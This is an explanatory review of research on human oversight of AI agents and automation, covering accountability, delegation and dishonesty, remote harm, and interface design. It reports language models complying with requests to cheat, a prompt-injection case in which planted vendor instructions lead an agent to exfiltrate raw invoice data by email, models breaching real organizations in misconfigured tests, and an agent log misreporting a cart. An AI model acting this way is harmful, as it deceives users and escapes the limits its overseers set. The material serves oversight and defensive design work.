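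*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later, more encouraging experiment. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. The study was small, with the students split across four conditions, and it doesn't show whether the effect lasts beyond one session.

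León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, found that among 40 participants, those who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources with an AI partner. Greater cooperation may not be what an employer wants from someone whose job includes refusing bad proposals.

Telling people about their responsibility seems to do less. In the hiring study, participants who were told about the errors the system could make checked its output more thoroughly, but those who were told about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better applicants.

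Skitka found something similar in another experiment, with 144 students. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they must verify them, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the training about errors significantly reduced this number, and it had no effect on omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect either.

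In both studies, people checked more when they learned how the system could fail, but not when they were reminded of their duty. If that holds for AI agents, a prompt such as "You are responsible for reviewing this action" is probably less useful than one describing what the agent tends to get wrong. Neither study tested such a prompt, and both concerned systems that gave recommendations rather than agents that act.

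Sharing the job with a second person did not help either. Half of the crews in Skitka's experiment had a pilot and a co-pilot, both responsible for watching the gauges and map, and they made about as many errors as people working alone. Across all crews, the average was 1.85 missed events out of six, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second person therefore helped much less than independent checking would, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for a task shared with others. *Check the box!* notes that this also happens when people share a task with a machine.

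Research outside automation gives no strong reason to expect a consistent benefit from accountability. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that holding people accountable for either their reasoning or the outcome had no significant effect on their moral attitudes. It also cites a meta-analysis in which the effect of accountability on performance ratings varied greatly, depending, for instance, on who held the raters accountable and whether they had to justify their ratings or could merely be identified.

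More accountability can also make supervision worse. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* warns that people who work with a much more capable system may intervene more than they should and worsen the results. An operator who expects to answer for every bad approval, but not for needless refusals, has an obvious reason to intervene too often.

Accountability sometimes seems to reduce automation bias, at least among students in simulators. It was unusually likely to work in Skitka's experiments because participants could check the aid's messages at a glance against correct information on the same screen, which they knew they could trust. An AI agent's operator may have nothing reliable to check against.

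### Blame without the means to prevent harm

When an operator can't check the agent's work, holding them accountable may do little more than get them blamed. In a 2019 paper, M. C. Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Operators can end up in this position without anyone intending it. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles about oversight in safety-critical industries, concludes that operators remain responsible for the consequences even as they become less involved in the system and understand it less. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* reports that observers such as managers may also overestimate how much a user contributed to an outcome, and so may hold the user responsible for a failure when trusting the system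 was reasonable.

Passi and Singh see the same risk in how companies present AI agents. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission and they could stop it at any time. Passi and Singh object that buttons for intervening are of little use to people who can't tell when to press them. The builders of the agents they observed put more effort into intervention than into helping people understand and observe the system. Passi and Singh think this is partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

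Asking operators to justify their approvals might not solve this. The drone participants answered three questions about their reasoning after every decision, and Faas and colleagues report that participants could give sensible reasons even though the task was hard and they often chose wrongly. One wrote, "The camera broke, I couldn't continue the flight path." A company that keeps such explanations will have a record that the operator considered each decision. That record could make the operator look more culpable after an accident, even if requiring explanations had not made the accident less likely.

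Some operators in a moral crumple zone will blame themselves for something they could not have prevented, as people in the drone study may have done. Others will feel, with some justification, that the decision was never theirs. The arrangement is fair only if the blame matches what the operator could have done, and neither a questionnaire about feelings nor a contract that assigns legal duties can show that.

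### What makes responsibility fair?

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a bad outcome only if two conditions are met. Faas and colleagues describe a causal condition, that the person caused the outcome or contributed to it, and an epistemic condition, that the person understood the situation well enough. For a drone operator, the epistemic condition means understanding why the drone is about to crash and how to prevent it.

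Saghafian and colleagues use similar terms but set slightly different requirements. They write that an overseer needs "epistemic access", enough knowledge to understand the system's operations, and "causal power", the ability to intervene when necessary. Someone can contribute to an outcome without being able to change it. In the drone study, the people who clicked the only available action in the last round contributed to the crash only in a weak sense, because the drone would have crashed whatever they did.

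Suppose an agent tidying a company's shared drive shows an office manager the message "Remove 214 unused files" with a single button marked Approve. She clicks it, and the agent deletes the only copies of last year's contracts.

Her click contributed to the loss. Whether she could have prevented it depends on what the agent would have done if she had not clicked. If it would have waited, she could have stopped it by doing nothing, although she may not have known that. If it would have gone ahead after a minute, the button gave her no control and only recorded her consent. A Deny button would clearly let her stop the deletion, but she would need to be able to edit the list to save the contracts and let the agent remove the rest.

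She also needed to know which files the agent meant, how it had decided they were unused, and whether anyone could restore them. The message included none of this. A Deny button would not add this information, so she could prevent the harm only by luck or by refusing on principle.

She could have refused to approve what she didn't understand, which is a reasonable rule for rare and irreversible actions. But applying that rule to every action would stop most of the agent's work, and an employer who introduced the agent to save time is unlikely to accept that for long.

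An operator's ignorance doesn't always excuse her. She bears some of the blame if the list of files was one click away and she had all afternoon to look, but not if she had ten seconds and would have had to work through a log of several thousand words. The test is what she could reasonably have learned in the time available, which depends largely on the people who designed the interface and set the workload.

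A veto gives operators causal power only if they can tell in time when to use it. Cummings describes a case in which operators had a veto but little opportunity to use it well. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training on a very complex system.

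More time and a better display may not be enough if the operator lacks the right expertise. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, one task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher explained that an agent can shift every label by one video frame when it moves data between two programming languages, because one counts from zero and the other from one. The program still runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. A person who didn't know about this kind of mistake could easily approve the result, even with all the data on screen and a working Deny button.

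Passi and Singh therefore divide effective oversight into four parts: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when it fails. The first two correspond roughly to the epistemic condition and the last two to causal power. Passi and Singh argue that operators can't supply these alone. Builders decide what operators can inspect and change, and the organizations that deploy agents decide how much time, training and authority operators have. They recommend that organizations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and subject expertise for it, and that they secure access to the relevant records and an independent review when something goes wrong. In the case of the lost contracts, such a review would also examine why the message didn't list the files and who decided that the manager should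 approve it.

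## Do wording, distance and game-like displays change what people order?

The office manager who lost last year's contracts had approved a vague request from an agent. Operators also give vague instructions, sometimes because the vagueness suits them. A landlord can tell a pricing agent to maximize rent without asking how, and may prefer not to know. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people request more cheating from a machine when they don't have to state it explicitly.

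### Four ways to report a die roll

Participants privately watched ten die rolls and reported each result. They earned one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, whatever the die had shown. Ten honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, so someone who reported ten sixes and earned 60 cents would gain about 25 cents by lying.

In the first study, 597 people reported their rolls in one of four ways.

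| Who or what reported | What participants had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | State what the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Pick one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

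In a second study, with 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose to report for themselves instead. About half of them still used the machine, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as before, with people asking for more cheating when the interface was vaguer. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the interface was vague, but the share was about the same for all three interfaces.

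The researchers explain this by the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has plainly told the machine to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that they only set a goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who had to write out the rules also cheated more than people who reported for themselves, a difference the researchers had not predicted.

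The percentages also depend on how the study counted honesty. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so 14% of people choosing at random would have been counted as honest, close to the 15% observed. With the three training sets, random choice would give 33%. Some people who chose the middle of the dial may have been unsure what it did. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported rolls, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held. The dial did produce more cheating, but probably fewer people set out to cheat than the 15% honesty rate suggests.

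### Asking in one's own words

People usually instruct AI agents by typing, and can be as vague or as precise as they like. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for the same die-roll task, one set for a human and one for a machine. The participants described about 25% of these instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the rate among people who wrote rules. Outside raters put the figure at 40%, still well below the rate for the dial.

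Typing may make people more honest because they have to choose the words themselves, but this is a guess. Another possible explanation is that these participants also did the task themselves, unlike the people who used the dial in the first study.

This study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the two kinds of agent responded very differently. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them to comply, yet about half refused when told to cheat fully. When the researchers gave the same instruction to four language models, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

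Another experiment made the task more like ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time people did request slightly more dishonesty from machines than from humans. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Köbis and colleagues report that the models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, again more than the human agents did.

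A human assistant who objects to an order makes the person who gave it reconsider. If a software agent rarely objects, the wording of the interface may be the only thing that prompts the operator to do so. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. They also suggest that people should always have the option of doing the task themselves. In the two typing studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

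*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a game where players must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Players in that game benefit from cooperating, whereas participants in the die-roll task gain only by lying.

### Calling it cheating

The four interfaces in the first study differed in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues therefore kept the dial, as a slider, and changed one thing at a time in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025).

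The 788 participants set the slider to a value from 1 to 7. Half saw the original labels, "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and half saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". Half of each group could also preview what the algorithm would do, in a table showing ten example rolls, the number the algorithm would report for each at the current setting, and the two totals.

The new labels lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. With the original labels, the most common choice was 7, the maximum amount of cheating, which 31% of people picked. With the new ones, it was 1, which 30% picked. However, 20% of the people who saw the word "cheating" still chose the maximum.

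Changing a few words made people much more honest, but still less honest than when they don't delegate. About 95% of people are honest when they report for themselves, compared with 11% when they use the slider with the original labels and 30% when they use it with the blunt ones. These figures are only approximately comparable because the two papers used different groups of people and slightly different payments.

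The preview did not significantly change the setting participants chose, which averaged 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it. Participants did use the preview, since those who had it tried an average of 7.5 settings before deciding, compared with 2.8 for those without it, and were better at predicting what the algorithm would report.

People chose much the same settings even when the preview showed them exactly which rolls the machine would misreport. This counts against the idea that people cheat through a vague interface because they can avoid knowing what it will do. Perhaps they mind describing a lie more than knowing about one. The preview also showed how much each setting would pay, so it may have tempted some people while deterring others.

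An operator who sees a list of an agent's planned steps may be able to spot a mistake in it. But these results suggest that the list alone won't make someone reconsider a goal they already know is dubious.

It is less clear why the labels worked. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the labels made people morally uncomfortable. People who saw the blunt labels rated a high setting as less permissible (3.26 compared with 3.89) and felt less honest, although they had cheated less. But guilt ratings were low in every group, and the labels did not change them.

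Participants may also have inferred from the labels what the researchers expected of them. In a paid experiment, "maximize profit" may look like permission, while "maximize cheating" clearly signals disapproval. The study changed the labels at both ends, so it can't show whether "honesty" attracted people or "cheating" repelled them. Not every change of wording has this effect. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their original labels with "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

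The designers of the experiment also knew that any setting above 1 was dishonest, but the designer of a real interface rarely knows in advance which requests will be dishonest. If an accountant asks an agent to reduce a client's tax bill, the request may be legal, and a button marked "maximize tax evasion" would insult most of the people who used it. A factual description, such as "claim this trip as a business expense", would be fairer and could still make someone hesitate if the trip was a holiday. Neither paper tested factual descriptions like this.

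### Would the same wording prevent an injury?

The die-roll task predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite studies linking behaviour in the task to fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. All three involve a modest gain, a fair chance of getting away with it and a victim who is easy to ignore.

Physical harm, by contrast, is often an oversight. Suppose a factory operator tells a robot arm to speed up while a colleague is reaching into its path. The operator gains nothing from the injury and would have stopped the arm if they had thought of the colleague. A label that mentioned the person in the way might help, but one that appealed to the operator's honesty would not.

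People who deliberately order harm, as soldiers and police officers sometimes must, usually believe it is justified. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) found that seeing victims as less than human increased violence done for gain but did not increase violence that people saw as morally right. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, lists one replication attempt, which succeeded. Wording that restrains someone who is harming a stranger for money may therefore have little effect on someone who thinks the target deserves it.

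The die-roll results show that the form of an instruction can matter a great deal when people are tempted, but they are weak evidence of how many injuries a better label would prevent.

### Killing ladybugs from another room

Experimenters can't ethically ask people to hurt one another, so psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked them to kill insects. In their 2017 experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 students thought they were testing a machine that carried ladybugs along a conveyor belt into a grinder. Each student had to kill at least two of ten ladybugs and could choose to kill more. The grinder was fake, and no insects died.

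Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others saw and heard it by video link from another room. The researchers told half of these remote students that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was on the other side of the country. Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer insects than the remote students did. Whether the remote students thought the machine was nearby or thousands of kilometres away made no significant difference.

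In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), Katz, McManus and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same machine. Rutchick was one of the researchers, so the replication was not independent. They analysed data from 205 students, about half in the same room and half watching by video link.

Students in the same room killed an average of 4.37 insects beyond the required two, and remote students killed 4.96. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = .19). The researchers had planned their sample to detect an effect more than twice as large as this one, so the result is compatible with either a small effect of distance or none.

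Distance did affect how the students felt. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, which combined how troubled and upset they were with how little they enjoyed the task, remote students averaged 5.06 and the others 5.91. The 2017 experiment had found the reverse, a significant difference in killing but not in emotion. Katz and colleagues point out that all the effects were in the same direction and that a combined analysis found no significant difference between the two studies. Still, neither effect was significant in both.

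The researchers also propose that distance increases killing indirectly, by making people feel less bad about it. Students who reported less negative emotion killed more insects. But they rated their emotions afterward, and someone who has just killed ten ladybugs may prefer to say it wasn't upsetting. Katz and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the weaker emotion or the killing came first.

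The feeling of being far away was the only feature in the questionnaire that differed between the groups. Remote students did not find the task significantly less vivid or real, or think about it more abstractly. This suggests that a sharper picture would not necessarily make a remote operator feel closer to events, though the questionnaire measured each feature with only one or two items.

The researchers caution that killing a ladybug is very different from killing a person. The students also operated the machine directly, whereas an operator who instructs an AI agent is separated from the outcome by both a screen and the agent's own decisions. These experiments tested only the effect of the screen.

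### What the screen shows of the other person

A remote operator sees only what the display shows, and designers can change the display without changing how far away the operator is. *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (2023) reports three experiments in which software blurred people's faces on screen. Participants who divided money between themselves and another person kept more when that person's face was blurred. One of the experiments used live video calls. The results were less clear when participants decided how much to donate to charity.

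Descriptions can have a similar effect. When Rai and colleagues gave participants imagined scenarios, dehumanizing language made them more willing to harm strangers for money than humanizing language did.

These findings fit Cummings's idea of the interface as a moral buffer better than the distance results do. Distance itself may not matter much once people work through a screen. In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) had 24 people in Canada use a hand-held controller to make two robots move a bottle. One robot was in the room and the other was about 10,000 km away in Japan, but participants watched both on a monitor. They then rated the experience on a seven-point scale where 1 meant it felt like a video game.

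The robot in Japan scored 4.17 and the one in the room 4.88. The difference was not statistically significant, and both scores were on the "real robot" side of the scale. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and the robots were different models that gripped different bottles in different ways. Still, people who operated a robot on another continent through an ordinary video call did not, on the whole, feel that they were playing a game.

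### Do drone crews feel as if they are playing?

At least some drone pilots reject the charge, sometimes made by critics of drone warfare, that crews have a "PlayStation mentality" and kill casually because the screen and controls resemble a game. Mind Matters' *Will killer drones make killing easier?* (2018) relays the account of one drone pilot who had previously flown fast jets. He said that flying the drone felt very similar and that much of the information reached him in the same form as it had in a cockpit. His account can't settle the matter, because he is only one pilot and has a professional interest in the answer. But jet pilots may also see targets mainly through instruments, so some of the distance that people attribute to drones existed before them.

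*Not so remote drone warfare* (2021) calls it a myth that physical distance makes crews indifferent. It draws on years of contact with French crews and on interviews in 2020. This evidence is broader, but French crews are unusual because France stations its drone pilots in the region where they operate, closer to the fighting than crews who work from a base at home.

The medical evidence is more mixed. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, a study of brain activity during a virtual shooting task, cites a US Air Force finding that 4% of drone operators showed a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan ranged from 12% to 17%. These figures suggest that drone crews suffer less than soldiers on the ground, but that some still suffer a good deal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the work feels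 like a game.

The lower PTSD figure for drone crews may reflect their physical safety, so it doesn't show that they care less about killing. Soldiers in close combat may be shot at, injured or see friends die, and any of these can cause PTSD. Drone operators in a secure building avoid most of that danger. Researchers would need to compare people who faced similar danger, or none, but killed at different distances to separate the effect of danger from the effect of distance.

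PTSD may also be the wrong thing to measure. Moral injury is the lasting distress of someone who has done, or failed to prevent, something that violates their own moral beliefs. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, argues that distance does not reliably protect operators from moral injury. Operators may watch someone closely through sensors but have no direct way to help. They also lack the sense of moral permission that fighters can get from being in danger themselves.

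Drone crews may also watch a target for days. Katz and colleagues suggest that an operator who has seen someone's family and daily routine may come to view that person differently. A ladybug task that lasts a few minutes can't reproduce this. Long surveillance could make a remote operator feel closer to a target than a jet pilot who passes overhead once would.

So it seems that many drone crew members don't feel as if they are playing a game. But neither their testimony nor their rates of distress can show whether they order strikes more readily. An operator may be deeply upset by a strike they approved too quickly, while another may feel calm because they checked everything and were confident that the decision was right. A proper test would compare the decisions of crews who had the same information but worked at different distances or with different displays.

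People sometimes cite research on public opinion in this debate, though it concerns voters rather than operators. A 2018 book by Walsh and Schulzke examined whether drones affect public support for military force. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* lists one failed replication from 2020, in which support did not differ between people who read about drone strikes and people who read about ground troops.

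### Should a display protect the operator?

If watching people die harms operators, designers have a reason to show them less. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), an essay on responsibility for civilian deaths caused by military teams of humans and AI systems, describes two ways an interface can fail. It can encourage moral disengagement, in which operators don't feel responsible, or contribute to moral injury, in which they take on more responsibility than is reasonable for one person in a long chain of command. The essay calls the desirable state between the two moral engagement.

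One of its proposals is to use AI to limit the disturbing material that operators see, either by shortening their exposure or by filtering out the most severe content. This is humane and makes sense for someone who must review the aftermath of dozens of strikes, but it could be dangerous before a strike. The face-blurring experiments suggest that people treat others worse when the screen makes the others less recognizable, and a filter that hides a child from the operator might also remove the reason to call off the attack.

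A designer could reduce this conflict by showing the operator everything relevant to a decision before they make it, including upsetting details, and giving them more protection afterwards, when there is nothing left to decide. This would not fully solve the problem, because crews often have to check the result of one strike before planning the next. It also assumes that the system can tell which details are relevant.

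The essay sets no universal level for how strongly operators should experience the humanity of their targets. It argues that armed forces should align their interfaces with their own national ethical standards, and that building such systems without considering their effect on operators is negligent. This leaves the decision to the organization and gives designers a standard to check their displays against, but it protects civilians less if the national standard is poor.

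### What to borrow from strategy games

"Game-like" can describe a display that awards points, plays triumphant sounds or draws people as identical targets, or one that just shows many moving things on one map, as strategy games do. The worries about casual killing are mostly about the points, sounds and identical targets, while the practical case for borrowing from games is about the map.

In a typical strategy game, a player directs dozens of units at once. The map shows where each unit is, and selecting one shows its condition and current orders. When something goes wrong out of view, an alert takes the player to where it happened. Idle units are easy to find, and the player can queue several orders and cancel them later.

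Someone in charge of ten search drones after an earthquake needs much of the same information. On a map, the operator could immediately notice that two drones were searching the same street while none was covering the school, which ten separate video feeds would not reveal. The map could also show each drone's planned route, so the operator could redirect one before it flew towards a power line. Many people already know how to read this kind of display, which might shorten their training.

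This supports giving operators an overview, but the task doesn't need to feel like a game. The earthquake team has no use for a score, and a counter of "areas cleared" could do harm if operators hurried drones through difficult buildings to increase it. The designer should also leave out anything that implies a second chance, because operators can't restart a failed rescue the way a player reloads a saved game.

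Even a map without game-like styling shows a person as a dot, which removes far more detail than blurring their face would. Missing labels may matter too. Danielson et al. (2024) report five studies testing whether people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies rather than civilians, and so worry less about harming them. An unmarked dot on a military map could encourage that assumption. Labelling it "unidentified" would at least remind the operator that nobody has checked who the person is.

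For these reasons, an overview is better suited to monitoring than to ordering something irreversible. When the operator orders a drone to drop a heavy package of supplies, the interface could switch from the map to the camera and show a description of what is below and the age of the picture. The operator would still use the map for most of the shift, but would see the people below when a decision could injure them. No experiment described here compared such a design with a map alone. Researchers could do so fairly easily with simulated drones, though they would need to count the dangerous drops that operators approved as well as ask them how the task felt.

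### Test or live?

Many interfaces also tell operators whether their actions are real. A label such as "test", "demo" or "training" lets people learn and make mistakes without fear, but it may lead them to approve actions they would refuse in live operation. This is often reasonable, since refusing a harmless simulated command protects nobody.

It isn't clear how far behaviour in a test predicts behaviour when the consequences are real. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, 2018) describes it as an open question whether people's answers to imaginary moral dilemmas predict what they would do in a real one. The ladybug researchers evidently thought it mattered that students believed they were killing insects. They built a convincing grinder, questioned the students afterwards and excluded ten who had not believed it. Some of Anthropic's paid testers, who approved dangerous commands in a test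 environment, might have been more careful with their own files.

An organization that measures its operators only in drills may therefore misjudge how they will behave on the job. It could be too pessimistic if people take drills less seriously, or too optimistic if they behave better because they know someone is assessing them.

The label "test" can also be false, which is a more serious problem. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports the company's disclosure that its models broke into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. Anyone who relied on the label would have been wrong about what the models could affect.

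If a screen shows "live" during a drill, the operator takes more care than necessary. Showing "test" while the agent is connected to real systems is much worse, because the operator may knowingly approve a destructive action in the belief that it will destroy nothing. The operator can then reasonably feel no responsibility for the harm, since the interface misinformed them about whether the action was real.

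Basing the label on what the agent can reach would be safer than basing it on a setting someone chose when creating the session. Before showing "test", the software could check whether the agent has access to the internet, to real accounts or to a physical machine. If it found any such access, or could not run the check, the screen would say "live". The label could also state something an engineer can verify, such as "Simulated robots only, no connection to the warehouse", because "test mode" may mean only that someone intended the session to be a test.

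If the interface shows "live" by default, operators will see it during every drill and may learn to ignore it. For routine training, it is therefore worth making the isolation reliable enough that the interface can accurately show "test". With a physical robot, the simplest way may be to disconnect the motors, so that a mistaken order can't move anything, whatever the screen shows.

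## What should the interface show before and after an action?

Operators can see from a "live" label that an agent's actions are real, but they also need to know what each action will do and, afterwards, what it did. Suppose an agent notices that someone has booked the same hotel twice and offers to cancel one booking. The interface could report four things about this.

Before the agent acts, the interface could show what the agent intends to do, such as "Cancel the Friday booking", or the predicted effect, such as the operator losing a £90 deposit and keeping the smaller room. Afterwards, it could show the result of the command, for example that the hotel's website accepted the cancellation form, or the current state of the world, in this case the bookings the hotel now holds in the operator's name.

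Any of these can be right while another is wrong. The agent may intend to cancel the duplicate but be mistaken about the deposit. The website may accept the form before staff confirm the cancellation, so the hotel still holds both bookings. If the screen then shows "Booking cancelled", it presents the result of a command as the state of the world, and the operator has no reason to ring the hotel.

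### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The same confusion contributed to the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in a reactor's cooling system. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

A light in the control room showed only whether the electromagnet that opened the valve had power. When the control system cut the power to close the valve, the light went out, and the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. Nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve in the same pipe, and part of the reactor core melted.

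The light was one of several causes. Thermometers beyond the valve gave high readings, which were indirect evidence of its real position, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the operators attributed the heat to that. The light made this evidence easier to dismiss. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling water because another instrument suggested that the system was too full.

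Software agents can mislead people in the same way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked the agent to order a pizza, then added garlic puffs and fries to the request. The participant believed the log, which listed all three items as added to the cart, but the browser's cart held only two.

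A designer can avoid this by having the interface check the actual state instead of inferring it from the command. After adding an item, the software could reload the cart and count its contents. After telling a robot to close its gripper, it could use a sensor to check whether the gripper is holding anything. Until that reading arrives, the screen can show "Command sent, not yet confirmed". The screen also needs to show when the reading was taken, because a gate that was closed ten minutes ago may be open now, and a remote link adds delay.

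### Announcing the next action

Many interfaces announce what the agent is about to do as well as showing the results, because results come too late for the operator to prevent the action. These announcements might also strengthen operators' sense of agency. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of research on automation and agency, that sense depends partly on how easily people choose an action and partly on whether its effect matches their prediction. When the system chooses the action, the operator may have no prediction to compare with the result, and an announcement could supply one.

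Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested the effect of messages about what a system would do next in two experiments with an aircraft-supervision task. The messages made people accept the system more readily and improved performance. They conclude that such messages could help people maintain a strong sense of control in supervisory work.

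However, in the robot game that Berberian's group had studied earlier, displaying the automation's planned actions did not change how much control people said they had. This may be because the players were steering the robot themselves and needed the display less.

Greater acceptance is useful when the system is right, but an operator who accepts its actions more readily will also let more of its mistakes through. A rise in acceptance therefore doesn't show that the operator prevents more harm.

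### Showing how confident the machine is

An interface can also show the system's confidence in its choice. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (*Cognition*, 2022) tested this with a task in which people steered around obstacles. Some conditions let participants choose the direction, and some showed them the system's confidence in the direction to take.

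When participants could see the system's confidence, they had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better. They also rated the system more favourably.

People also had a stronger sense of agency when they did not have to make the choice. This is more surprising, because people in Berberian's autopilot task felt less agency as the automation took over. The *Cognition* study attributes its result to lower mental effort, which suggests that help with a hard choice can make people feel more capable. The review describes a similar experiment from 2015, in which players moved a dot using controls that responded with a delay. Players felt more agency when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out all of them.

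In both cases, people felt more in control while having less say over what happened. The review acknowledges that this feeling can be an illusion, and argues that designers have to weigh the ethical problem of creating it against benefits such as keeping operators engaged. The illusion is dangerous for someone who may need to stop an agent, because they may discover only in an emergency that they can't.

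A confidence display helps an operator catch errors only if it shows lower confidence when the agent is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent marks 100 actions as "90% sure". If about 90 of them are correct, the operator can sensibly spend more time on actions with lower confidence. If only 60 are correct, the display encourages the operator to skip 40 mistakes.

Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, warns that an agent's fluent language can make it seem more competent than it is. He proposes replacing progress bars with a map that shows how each action serves the operator's goal and how uncertain the agent is about each branch of the task. The proposal is conceptual, not an experimental result, but such a map would at least show the operator when the agent had misunderstood the goal.

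### A permitted email that completes a forbidden task

An action's effect can be hard to predict from the action alone, because it may depend on something the agent did much earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".

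Partway through, the agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to email the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. An approval prompt that describes only this step gives the operator no reason to refuse, but approving it would send out the data the user wanted to keep private.

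Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because people can recognize it only by relating the request to earlier steps. An email to a forbidden address would be a local violation, which is visible in the request itself.

They designed an approval prompt for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles:

1. Repeat the user's original restriction word for word, so that the operator does not have to remember it.
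2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record instead of the agent's description, and check again if any of them change after the review.
3. State the combined effect of the proposed action and the relevant earlier steps in one place.
4. Link each claim to the recorded events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The ledger entry for the invoices records that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the email would send it to the auditor. It does not label this a violation, so the operator still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

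The evidence comes from separate software that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files each file came from. If the agent creates a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits all their ancestors, so its ancestry L(z′) includes L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ). The raw invoices therefore stay in the file's ancestry however often the agent copies or renames it.

This cautious rule makes the ledger's sentence less informative than it looks. A file containing only totals also comes from the raw rows, because the agent has to add them up, so the operator has to open the linked events to find out whether the agent copied the rows or only added them. Wording such as "contains 412 individual invoices" would be easier to judge, but the software would have to inspect the file to produce it.

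### Did the ledger help?

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half about legitimate proposals and half about malicious ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate proposals approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
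| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved 66 of 120 malicious proposals with the short description, 39 with the log, and 29 with the ledger, so most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. But the researchers added the log and the original restriction together, so the restriction alone may explain much of the drop. This would be worth testing, because the restriction is one quoted sentence and takes far less time to read than a log.

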